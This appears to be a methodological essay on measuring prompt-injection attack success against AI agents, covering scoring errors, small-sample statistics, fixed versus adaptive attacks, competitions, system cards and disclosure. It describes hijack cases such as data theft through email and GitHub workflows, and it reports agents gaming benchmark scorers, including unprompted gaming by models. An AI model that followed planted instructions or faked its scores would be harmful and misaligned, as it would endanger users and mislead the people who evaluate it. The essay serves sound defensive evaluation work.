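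False positives do most damage when attacks rarely succeed. With a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. If a tester has estimated both error rates from hand-checked cases, the formula can be turned around:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The estimates should come from the same system and the same kind of attack, since the error rates can differ between them.

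State checks make mistakes too, usually because they look for too narrow a trace. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of scorer on 155 attacks hidden in skills or in the files around them. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each attack has its own rule-based check, and GPT-5.5 also scored the records of the runs without seeing the checks' results.

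The rules and the judge agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of cases across three combinations of harness and model. For Codex with GPT-5.4, the rules counted 69 successes and the judge counted 66. They disagreed on 11 cases, with seven counted only by the rules and four only by the judge. Kappa is about 0.86, so the agreement is good even after correcting for chance. Jin and colleagues sensibly keep the rules as their main measure, since anyone can rerun them, and use the judge to look for successes that the rules miss.

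### Agents that exploit the scorer

A scorer also has to give correct results when the agent tries to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks by trying to get a high score without doing the work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The audit found 219 flaws in eight classes. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the scorer in the same environment, while others relied on output that the agent could change or left the answers where the agent could read them.

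BenchJack was told to cheat, so its results show what is possible, not what agents usually do. But Wang and colleagues also cite tests by the evaluator METR in which two 2025 models gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs without being told to. All ten benchmarks measure ability, so an agent gains by faking success. In a security test, the ordinary task is most exposed to such cheating, because an agent that fakes its task score looks more useful than it is. An agent that can edit the evidence for an attack could also look safer than it is.

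The problem directly affects at least one security test. SkillSafetyBench takes its ordinary tasks and their scoring from SkillsBench, one of the ten benchmarks that BenchJack broke. The main flaw in SkillsBench was poor separation between agent and scorer. SkillSafetyBench's task scores therefore deserve a little less trust, although this doesn't mean that any agent cheated, and the checks for attacks are separate.

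Repairing a benchmark works if its basic design is sound. Wang and colleagues had a second agent fix each flaw and then ran BenchJack again. Within three rounds, the share of tasks it could cheat on fell from near 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks with good isolation. On benchmarks with weaker designs, the fixes stopped the original trick, but BenchJack found another. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) also suggests planting canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one appears in an agent's output, the tester should discard the score. GitInject avoids part of the problem by reading GitHub's records from outside the machine the agent runs on.

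### What five runs can show

Even with perfect scoring, a small number of runs leaves an attack's true success rate uncertain. A common way to state this uncertainty is the observed rate plus or minus a margin calculated from that rate. But if an attack never succeeds in, say, five runs, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the attack can't work.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, and its ends are

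(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no successes, p̂ is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For five runs this is 3.84/8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that works 43.4% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in 17 tries, which is unlucky but not absurd.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
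|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 43.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 23.1% to 88.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 56.6% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| 0 of 73 | 0% to 5.0% |

The upper end falls below 5% when z²/(n + z²) is less than 0.05, which requires n to be more than 19z², or about 73 clean runs. At GitInject's one to two minutes per live run, testing one attack on one configuration takes one to two and a half hours. A team can spend that long on its most important entries, but probably not on hundreds of entries every time a new model comes out.

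The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's requirement that a reported hijack work at least half the time. Three successes in five runs is an observed rate of 60%, but the true rate could be 25% or 85%, so OpenAI could pay for such a report without knowing whether the attack meets its requirement. With five runs, only a perfect score puts the whole interval above 50%. An attack that keeps succeeding 60% of the time needs about 100 runs to do the same.

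Isbarov and colleagues state these limits for their own five-run results and don't treat a failed attack as evidence that the workflow is secure. Their GitHub results are more informative together than individually. They tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, of which 15 worked in all five runs and eight failed in all five. If all eight had a true success rate of 20%, the chance of all 40 runs failing would be about 1 in 7,500. Most of the eight rates must therefore be low, although one of them could still be fairly high.

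### Twenty attempts at 5%

The formula used earlier for a 10% attack also gives the chance that a 5% attack succeeds at least once in 20 independent attempts:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A test with five runs would miss this attack altogether 77% of the time.

The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 20 companies' mail assistants, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 19. Sending 20 copies of the message to one company chosen at random then succeeds with a probability of 5%, not 64%, because repeating the message never changes the result. In general, if targets differ in how vulnerable they are, repeating the same attack against one of them works less often than the formula predicts from the average. The 64% is therefore the highest success rate an attacker can expect from repeating the same attack, but an attacker who revises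 it after each failure may do better.

In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's responses. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. This happened because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 tries. Two systems with the same average can therefore differ considerably in how often they resist an attacker who keeps trying, so a tester should publish the number of successes for each scenario as well as the total.

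Counting repeated runs as separate cases can also make a result look more precise than it is. In the comparison of simulators with live GitHub runs, AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in the live runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 45% to 88% for the miss rate. Isbarov and colleagues ran every case five times in the simulator and got the same verdict each time. They rightly based the interval on the 14 attacks, because counting all 70 runs would have narrowed it to 60%–81% without adding any information about other attacks.

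Five runs of one payload also don't test whether the wording matters. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each payload for two attacks on Claude Code and ran each paraphrase once. All the paraphrases in the configuration file worked and none of those in the pull request's description did, which matched the results for the original payloads. Ten more runs of the original text would have taken the same effort and ruled out less, though the check covers only one model and one workflow.

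### The same 60 cases, three times

SkillSafetyBench provides a good example of how much can change when a team simply runs a test again. Jin and colleagues ran 60 of their 155 cases three times with Codex and GPT-5.4. The cases cover six areas of risk, with ten in each:

| Area of risk | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
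| Execution and runtime | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Output and data boundaries | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total successes | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The mean success rate is 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall result is reasonably stable, which is fair, but the results for individual areas are much less stable. Attacks on output and data boundaries had the fewest successes in the first run and the second most in the next. The first two runs both had 25 successes, but the changes within the areas mean that at least 12 of the 60 cases had a different outcome in the second run.

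Each of the 30 smaller categories has only two cases, so its number of successes can't vary by more than two. Jin and colleagues report that 27 of them varied by at most one success, which makes the categories look steadier than they are. The other three went from no successes to two or the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that these counts are too small for ranking categories.

The success rate also depends on whether you count attempts or attacks. Adding up the highest count from any one run in each area of the table gives 33, so at least 33 of the 60 attacks (55%) worked at least once in three runs. For an attacker with three tries, that figure matters more than the 43.9%. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly ask testers to report the worst case and the spread as well as the mean.

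Rerunning the same cases doesn't show how different cases would have turned out. If the 60 cases were a random sample of similar attacks, 25 successes would give an interval of 30% to 54%, which is much wider than the spread between runs. Small gaps in a ranking therefore mean little. The two highest success rates among the nine combinations of harness and model in the full benchmark, 50.3% and 49.7%, differ by one case out of 155. The lowest, 15.5% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, is far enough below the others for the difference to be real.

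### Whether the agent still does its job

An attack success rate can be low because the agent is not capable enough to carry out the attack, as happened with the weaker models in AgentDojo. Testers should therefore also report how well the agent performs ordinary tasks, both with and without an attack.

In SkillSafetyBench, attacks succeeded 33.5% of the time against Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 and 41.8% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.5. But Codex completed only 17.4% of users' tasks with MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 42.6% with GPT-5.5. Some of the apparent resistance with MiniMax-M2.7 may only reflect that the agent didn't get far enough for the attack to matter. The evidence of resistance is more convincing for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which had the lowest attack success rate and completed 40.0% of tasks.

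Tests of defences also need to report counts and uncertainty. When Jin and colleagues gave Codex extra written guidance on which files to trust, successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 out of 60, and fully completed tasks fell from 20 to 15. The drop in attacks is encouraging, but it comes from one run and isn't much larger than chance could produce. With a set of automatic guardrails for Claude Code, successful attacks rose from 19 to 20 and completed tasks fell from 20 to 17, even though the guardrails blocked risky actions in six cases.

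Better security doesn't always reduce the useful work an agent completes. *Prismata* (2026) describes a defence for web agents that cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. It also raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%, presumably because hijacked agents rarely finish the user's task. The protected agents still failed at more than three quarters of their tasks under attack. *Prismata* separately counts how often the defence neutralised an attack, since an agent sometimes ignores planted text without any help.

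Measuring task completion and attack success in the same run gives still more information. In one SkillSafetyBench set of 60 attacked runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 19 tasks, and the attack also succeeded in eight of those. These eight are probably the most worrying, because the user receives finished work, as in the mail attack.

Runs that stop early need a separate count. In some SkillSafetyBench runs with Codex and GPT-5.5, the model provider's own safety filter stopped the agent before it had produced anything, and the benchmark recorded that no attack was observed. The filter protected the user but left the task undone, and a tester cannot tell from these runs whether the agent would have followed the planted instructions.

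## Replaying fixed attacks or searching for new ones

An attack success rate applies only to the attack texts used in the test. A tester can run the same saved payloads against every agent, or use adaptive attacks, which a person or program revises after seeing how the agent responds.

Fixed payloads are good for comparisons. If two assistants receive the same malicious email in the same inbox, a consistent difference in the results comes from the assistants. They also show whether a known flaw has returned, for example when a payload that stopped working after one update works again after the next. Adaptive attacks are useful for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since a real attacker can rewrite an email that fails.

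We learn more from a fixed test when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If the payload works, the agent is vulnerable to the technique. If it fails, the cause may be wording that an attacker could easily change. The developer may also have trained the model on that payload, because public payloads are the easiest to collect.

### From 11% to 81% on one model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, demonstrated the problem in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the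 user tasks in the office environment. On the tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Setting tasks aside matters because an attack can fit the tasks used to develop it too closely to work on others. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The model had improved against the old attacks, but anyone who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk from new ones.

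CAISI also tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately. The model dates from October 2024, so the numbers are out of date. The design is still good, because testers develop an attack on some tasks and then use it unchanged on others, so anyone who has the text can rerun it.

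### One template against 800 tries

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For agents, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template. In the adaptive attack, one language model proposed texts, another graded how far each had got, and the most promising ones became the starting point for the next round. The search had up to 800 tries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded against two of the four models:

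| Protection | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Marking trusted text (Spotlighting) | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI detector | 0% | 81% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard detector | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% |
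| Model Armor detector | 0% | 56% | 28% | 90% |
| Comparison with a second run (MELON) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

GPT-5 Mini scores a perfect 0% on the fixed attack in every row, even with no protection at all. The fixed test therefore loses its main advantage here, since it can't even rank the protections. The search separates them, with success rates from 47% to 81%. (The Protect AI figures leave out some attacker goals that the detector made impossible, which may be why 81% is higher than the rate with no protection.)

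Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based protections made the models no more robust. This fits three of the four models they tested, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They ran the search only once per scenario and report that its results vary widely between runs, so someone should repeat the GPT-5 Mini result before relying on it or dismissing it.

The comparison is also a little unfair to fixed attacks, because it compares one template with up to 800 texts from the search. An equally large set of varied texts, all written in advance, would be a useful control. Still, the search rarely needed that many. When it succeeded against the unprotected models, it took a median of 13 tries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

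An adaptive attacker can also look harmless if the test ends too early. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks over several rounds and sees the agent's earlier responses. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn.

Few real attackers are likely to make hundreds of tries against one assistant. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large resources anyway because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A company deciding what to buy needs to know both. They acknowledge that detectors still block some unsophisticated attacks. A failed search doesn't prove that an agent is secure, because a better search might succeed. A search's result is therefore a minimum for what the strongest attacker could do, and may be far more than a casual attacker would achieve.

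### A competition, and a replay of its winners

People can search for attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

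Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Success also required hiding the attack, which lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, hidden or not.

The attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report do not establish an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The researchers claim they do because participants knew more than real attackers usually do. But the rates average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, so an expert could do better. They also leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user.

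After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues turned its results into a fixed test. They selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model that could handle the scenario. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but in the replay its rate of 45% was lower than those of Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

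The replay results depend heavily on which model the attacks had worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester who replayed only the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though participants had hijacked it in 13 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that models increasingly resist known static attacks, which makes benchmarking harder.

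Even the 2.5% for Opus 4.5 includes successes from attacks that people had developed against that model. These attacks made up under 2% of the set, but at least half of them worked again, so they account for about a third or more of the successes. Without them, the rate would be 1.7% at most.

A newer model has a similar advantage, because a fixed set contains no attacks developed against it. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, and the replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage can't explain the whole gap, because at most 369 attacks in the set were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without them its rate would still be at least 36%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these attacks better, but the replay doesn't show how it would do against people who were trying to beat it.

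Many winning attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them against the same model, which isn't surprising because an attack could enter the set after working only once. If a payload works half the time, a single failed replay after an update is weak evidence that the flaw was fixed. A catalogue should record how often each saved payload worked on its original target, so that later testers know how many replays they need to check whether a flaw has returned.

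### Changing one factor at a time

Fixed and adaptive tests usually differ in several ways at once, including the attack texts, the number of tries and what the attacker knows. Changing only one of these shows how much it matters. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates variables in this way.

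In one comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* measures how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The defence, MELON, detects injections by running the model a second time with the user's request replaced. Against Llama-3.3-70B protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when it knew exactly how MELON works. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore look better in a test than it will after its developers publish the details.

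The competition replay isolates the effect of letting a model reason before it acts. Against Kimi K2, 30% of the attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it. The set includes attacks that people had developed against the version with reasoning but none developed against the version without it, so the real benefit may be larger than five percentage points.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) is a much smaller study. Its four experiments separately vary the position of the planted text in the task, the model, the style of the payload and the limit on the agent's turns. All four use the same 20 scenarios and scorer. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the text was planted at the first position and never at the fourth or fifth.

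If each position had one run per scenario, the 95% intervals are 39% to 78% for the first position and 0% to 16% for each of the last two. The drop is therefore real, but the rate at any one position is uncertain. Position alone may not explain the drop, because the agent had at most five turns and may have had none left to act on the text when it met it late. Changing position and turn limit separately can miss an effect that depends on both, so a tester would have to try the late positions again with a higher limit to find it.

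### Prompt injection in system cards

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. A useful card gives the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker had. The table combines figures VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 with later figures The Decoder reports for newer Claude models.

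| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.6% |
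| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

A report could accurately give the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 as 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts allowed. The two rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards reduced the number of successes from 11 to 8. That is encouraging, but 14 scenarios are too few to measure the effect precisely.

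The Gray Swan results can be compared with each other because the models were given the same test with the same budget. Anthropic called the Mythos 5 result the best yet on this benchmark, and Opus 5 has since improved on it. None of these figures can be compared with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, which comes from a different test with more than 13 times as many attempts.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Even if future attacks resemble the tested ones, 0 successes out of 129 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.9%. The result is much stronger evidence if an attacker searched hard in each scenario than if the test replayed old payloads.

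OpenAI's cards separate direct from indirect attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If these are shares of single attempts, about one indirect attack in 35 gets through, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier model. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

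These scores, including Fable 5's 2.8% and GPT-6 Sol's 97.13%, don't carry over to later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection in agents.

### The cost of searching, and what to write down

Adaptive tests take far more runs than replays. Nasr and colleagues found that their search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, so a limit of 200 would lose little. At one to two minutes per live run on GitHub, 200 tries would take three to seven hours for one scenario, and 80 scenarios run one after another would take 11 to 22 days. Most teams will have to search in a simulator, or search live for only a few important entries.

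The result also depends on who is attacking. In the competition, four people each contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked across scenarios. The largest family had 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the person who created it had not taken part, several models would probably have looked safer.

Differences in skill also complicate comparisons between people and programs. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the search and the human participants attacked the same 29 scenarios. People broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by people if any participant succeeded, and hundreds may have tried. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a current model would probably do better.

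Success rates per attempt in human contests can even rise when a defence is added. In one scenario, Nasr and colleagues ran the contest with and without the PromptGuard detector. The success rate was higher with the detector for five of the six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is more likely that different people took part, or that some of them reused an attack that worked, than that the detector made the agents easier to hijack.

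Automated search can exploit the scorer. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, without really defeating the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Average success rates vary less than one might expect when a search is repeated. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports results for two search methods, each run three times on four models with the same 81 combinations of task and attacker goal. The standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.7 and 5.8 percentage points, and the same method did better on all four models. Results for a single scenario probably vary much more, which would fit the high variance that Nasr and colleagues describe.

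Baek and colleagues list the shortage of adaptive tests of defences among the things that make agent security studies hard to compare. More adaptive tests will help only if the testers record enough about the attacker. Besides the details that any proof of concept needs, such as the exact model and harness, a catalogue should state for each search:

- which safeguards were on, and whether the model could reason before acting
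- what the attacker could see, such as the agent's tool calls, a detector's score or a description of the defence
- who or what wrote the attacks, including the attacking model's version or the number and experience of the people
- the starting texts, and any models against which the attacker had already practised
- the maximum number of tries per scenario, the number actually used and the rule for stopping
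- which tasks the attacker used for development and which the tester set aside
- the result for each scenario, with the number of tries before the first success
- how often each successful attack worked again on the same target, and how much the result varied between independent searches

Testers should also state what counts as a try. In the competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts but submitted only about 68,000 of them for a verdict. The 8,648 successes give an overall success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

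## Deciding how much of an exploit to publish

A second team can check a published attack success rate only if it can run the same attack. But an attacker can also copy the published text and use it without understanding why it works. Publication can also make the test less reliable over time. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a model's training data may include a benchmark's test set, either directly or through generated examples. A model trained on published payloads may then look more secure than it is.

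A researcher who has made the mail attack work could publish the email itself, a description of how it works, or only the number of successful runs. Anyone can repeat the test if the email is published, but readers who see only the number have to trust the researcher. Most projects publish something in between.

### Telling the vendor first

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that can fix it, waits for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. Isbarov and colleagues sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full instructions for reproducing their attacks, along with proposed protections. They didn't separately report two of the eleven attacks, which belonged to a class that others had already made public. After the agreed period, they released the payloads for all eleven as part of GitInject.

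Anyone can now rerun these attacks, but a failed rerun would be hard to interpret. The release preserves the test but not the versions of GitHub and the models it originally ran on, and the companies may have changed their products because of the report. A reader can't tell from the failure alone whether a company fixed the flaw or the original result was wrong. Logs of the original runs, or a company's confirmation of the fix, would help settle this.

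Coordinated disclosure works best if there is a fix by the time the waiting period ends. Isbarov and colleagues defend publication partly on the grounds that any project owner can already apply easy protections. This is true of some attacks; for example, a one-line change prevents one of the access-token thefts. But they acknowledge that there is no easy workflow fix for a configuration file that makes a reviewing agent not report a security flaw. Harnesses trust these files because that trust is what makes the files useful, so such a payload could keep working long after the waiting period.

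Sometimes it isn't clear whom to tell about an attack. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) notified no vendor because its attacks belong to a known class, use only permissions that the user's task already grants, and don't depend on a defect in any one product. This is reasonable for the technique but less convincing for the payloads, since a company can train a model to resist a new payload even when the technique is old. *Breaking Agent Backbones* contacted all affected model providers so that they could patch their models before the attack data came out, even though prompt injection was already well known.

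### AgentNull and the competition

AgentNull is the most open of the projects. ThirdKeyAI publishes its demonstrations under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. The only stated safeguard is a disclaimer limiting the material to education and internal security research and forbidding attacks on systems without permission, but that won't stop a criminal. ThirdKeyAI also describes nine of the nineteen entries as mainly its own new ideas, so it can't defend publishing those nine by saying that attackers already knew about them.

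Readers can run everything in AgentNull, but its simulation-mode demonstrations may not show whether an attack works on a real model. There is little sign that attackers or defenders have used the repository, which had three stars and no forks on GitHub by October 2025.

The organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection competition gave different groups different amounts of data. Dziemian and colleagues set these terms:

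| Who | What they get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The test software without the payloads, plus 95 attacks on Qwen | The scenarios and scoring, and how their own attacks perform |
| People who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark | A model's score, but not the attacks behind it |
| Participating labs | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download | The results for those models |
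| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the competition data | All the results |

The 95 public attacks make up 3.5% of the 2,679 in the benchmark. The organisers chose attacks that had failed on every closed model, which limits the harm they can do but makes them a poor test. Running them on the competition's Claude or GPT models should give a success rate close to zero, whatever the models' real weaknesses. The public can therefore check how the test works but not the published success rates.

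It makes sense to give labs the attacks on their own models, because they are the ones who can make the models more resistant. But a lab could then train a model on those attacks and score better on the same benchmark. An outside reader couldn't tell whether the score came from attacks the model had already seen.

### Describing the mechanism without the payload

*FORGE* (2026) covers attacks that steer research agents with planted documents. It describes the method and gives abstract templates, but withholds the finished documents and the tools for making and planting them. According to the paper, the published material is enough for others to audit the weakness and compare defences.

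Readers can build their own version and see whether the technique works, but they can't check the reported success rate. If their version fails, the original result may have been wrong, or they may have written worse documents.

The effect of withholding an attack's text depends on how much the exact wording matters. When Isbarov and colleagues paraphrased two of their configuration-file attacks, every paraphrase worked. Withholding the original wording would have given little protection, and others could have checked the finding without it. The wording matters more in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, which scores each attack from 0 to 1 for how fully it achieves its goal. The 210 strongest attacks, which the researchers withheld, average 0.56, while the public ones average 0.18. Withholding the strongest keeps effective attacks from criminals, but also from anyone who wants to check the results.

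Before deciding whether to publish a payload, a catalogue's maintainers can ask a tester to write one from the description alone. If the tester's payload works about as well as the original, they have little reason to keep the original secret.

### Harmless markers and harmless stand-ins

A test can often show that an attack works without putting anything real at risk. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which covers flaws in agent skills, ran its attacks in isolated containers with imitation services and used marker files as evidence of success. For the mail attack, the tester could put a made-up secret in the inbox, and the scorer could check whether it reached an address the tester owns.

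Markers make an attack only slightly harder to verify, because the payload and steps stay the same. Readers can check everything except whether the agent would treat a real secret the same way, which it might not if the marker is obviously fake. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that save and reuse their own skills, uses credentials whose names identify them as fake, so a model may detect that it is being tested.

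Replacing the harmful part of the attack itself can sacrifice more. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attacker who can add files to an open-source library. When a user asks Claude Code or Codex to check the library's security, the agent runs a malicious program hidden among those files. The institute, a policy research group, published the files and instructions but replaced the malicious program with a harmless one. It offers the original to AI labs and researchers on request.

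With the public version, a reader can confirm that the agent runs an unfamiliar program from an untrusted source. But the institute reports that the agents also inspected the program and failed to recognise it as malicious. Readers can't test that claim with the public version because it contains nothing malicious. A stand-in works well if the agent never looks inside the file, but much less well if the attack depends on getting past the agent's inspection.

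### Delayed release and vetted access

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) combines a delay with restricted access. The researchers notified the providers of every model they tested, as well as the vendors of four browser agents and two attack detectors, and sent each a defence. They then started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if a fix is under way. After the embargo, they will release the complete payloads only on request and under research-use terms.

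Meanwhile, the paper gives one example from each family of payloads, the full text of the defence, and the full instructions for the model that judged the attacks. Readers can look for mistakes in the scoring rules and try the defence immediately, but they can't reproduce the success rates. Publishing the defence early is a good idea because it helps users during the embargo and reveals less than the payloads do.

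*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that wait for a trigger, withholds more. Some of its tests used live commercial services. The paper reports only aggregate rates at which attacks got past defences. The researchers are withholding the attack dataset and all product-specific details from the public until every affected vendor has had time to respond, so readers can't check any individual attack before then.

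Vetted researchers can request the paper's detector and a program that generates attack templates, but not finished payloads for the tested products. They can test the detector and train other detectors, but they can't reproduce the attacks on those products. Vetted access helps researchers verify a result only if it includes the material needed to reproduce it.

Access by request also requires someone to answer the requests and decide who counts as a researcher. The person holding the payloads may change jobs or stop checking the contact address. Independent researchers, who find many of these flaws, may have more trouble proving they are genuine than staff at a university or large company. A catalogue could reduce both problems by having an institution hold the payloads and by publishing the criteria for access.

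### Private test sets

The owner of a private test set keeps the payloads and runs them on other people's models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a set of 4,700 attacks from an earlier Gray Swan competition. The organisers planned to keep a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting, where a model learns to resist the known attacks but not new ones. Outsiders can see the scores and compare models, but they can't look for near-duplicates among the attacks, check individual verdicts or find out whether a developer has already seen part of the set.

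Publishing a weaker set of attacks alongside the private one gives outsiders something to run. *Breaking Agent Backbones* released its scenarios, code and weaker attacks. Because these attacks produce much lower scores, outsiders can't reproduce the published numbers, but they might be able to check the ranking of the models.

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker attacks produce the same ranking. When the researchers excluded the strongest attacks and selected a new set from the rest, most of the ranking stayed the same. In another check, a language model adapted the attacks to new scenarios and then back to the original ones, which made them less effective. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the original, where 1 means the same order. About one random ranking in ten would have matched at least as well, so this check only weakly supports relying on weaker attacks.

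A test set can also be private for a limited time. Jain and colleagues ran a competition with ten scenarios for development and 21 held-out scenarios for scoring, then described the 21 in detail in their paper. Readers can examine the scenarios that determined the scores, but the organisers will need new ones for another hidden test.

### The arguments for and against full disclosure

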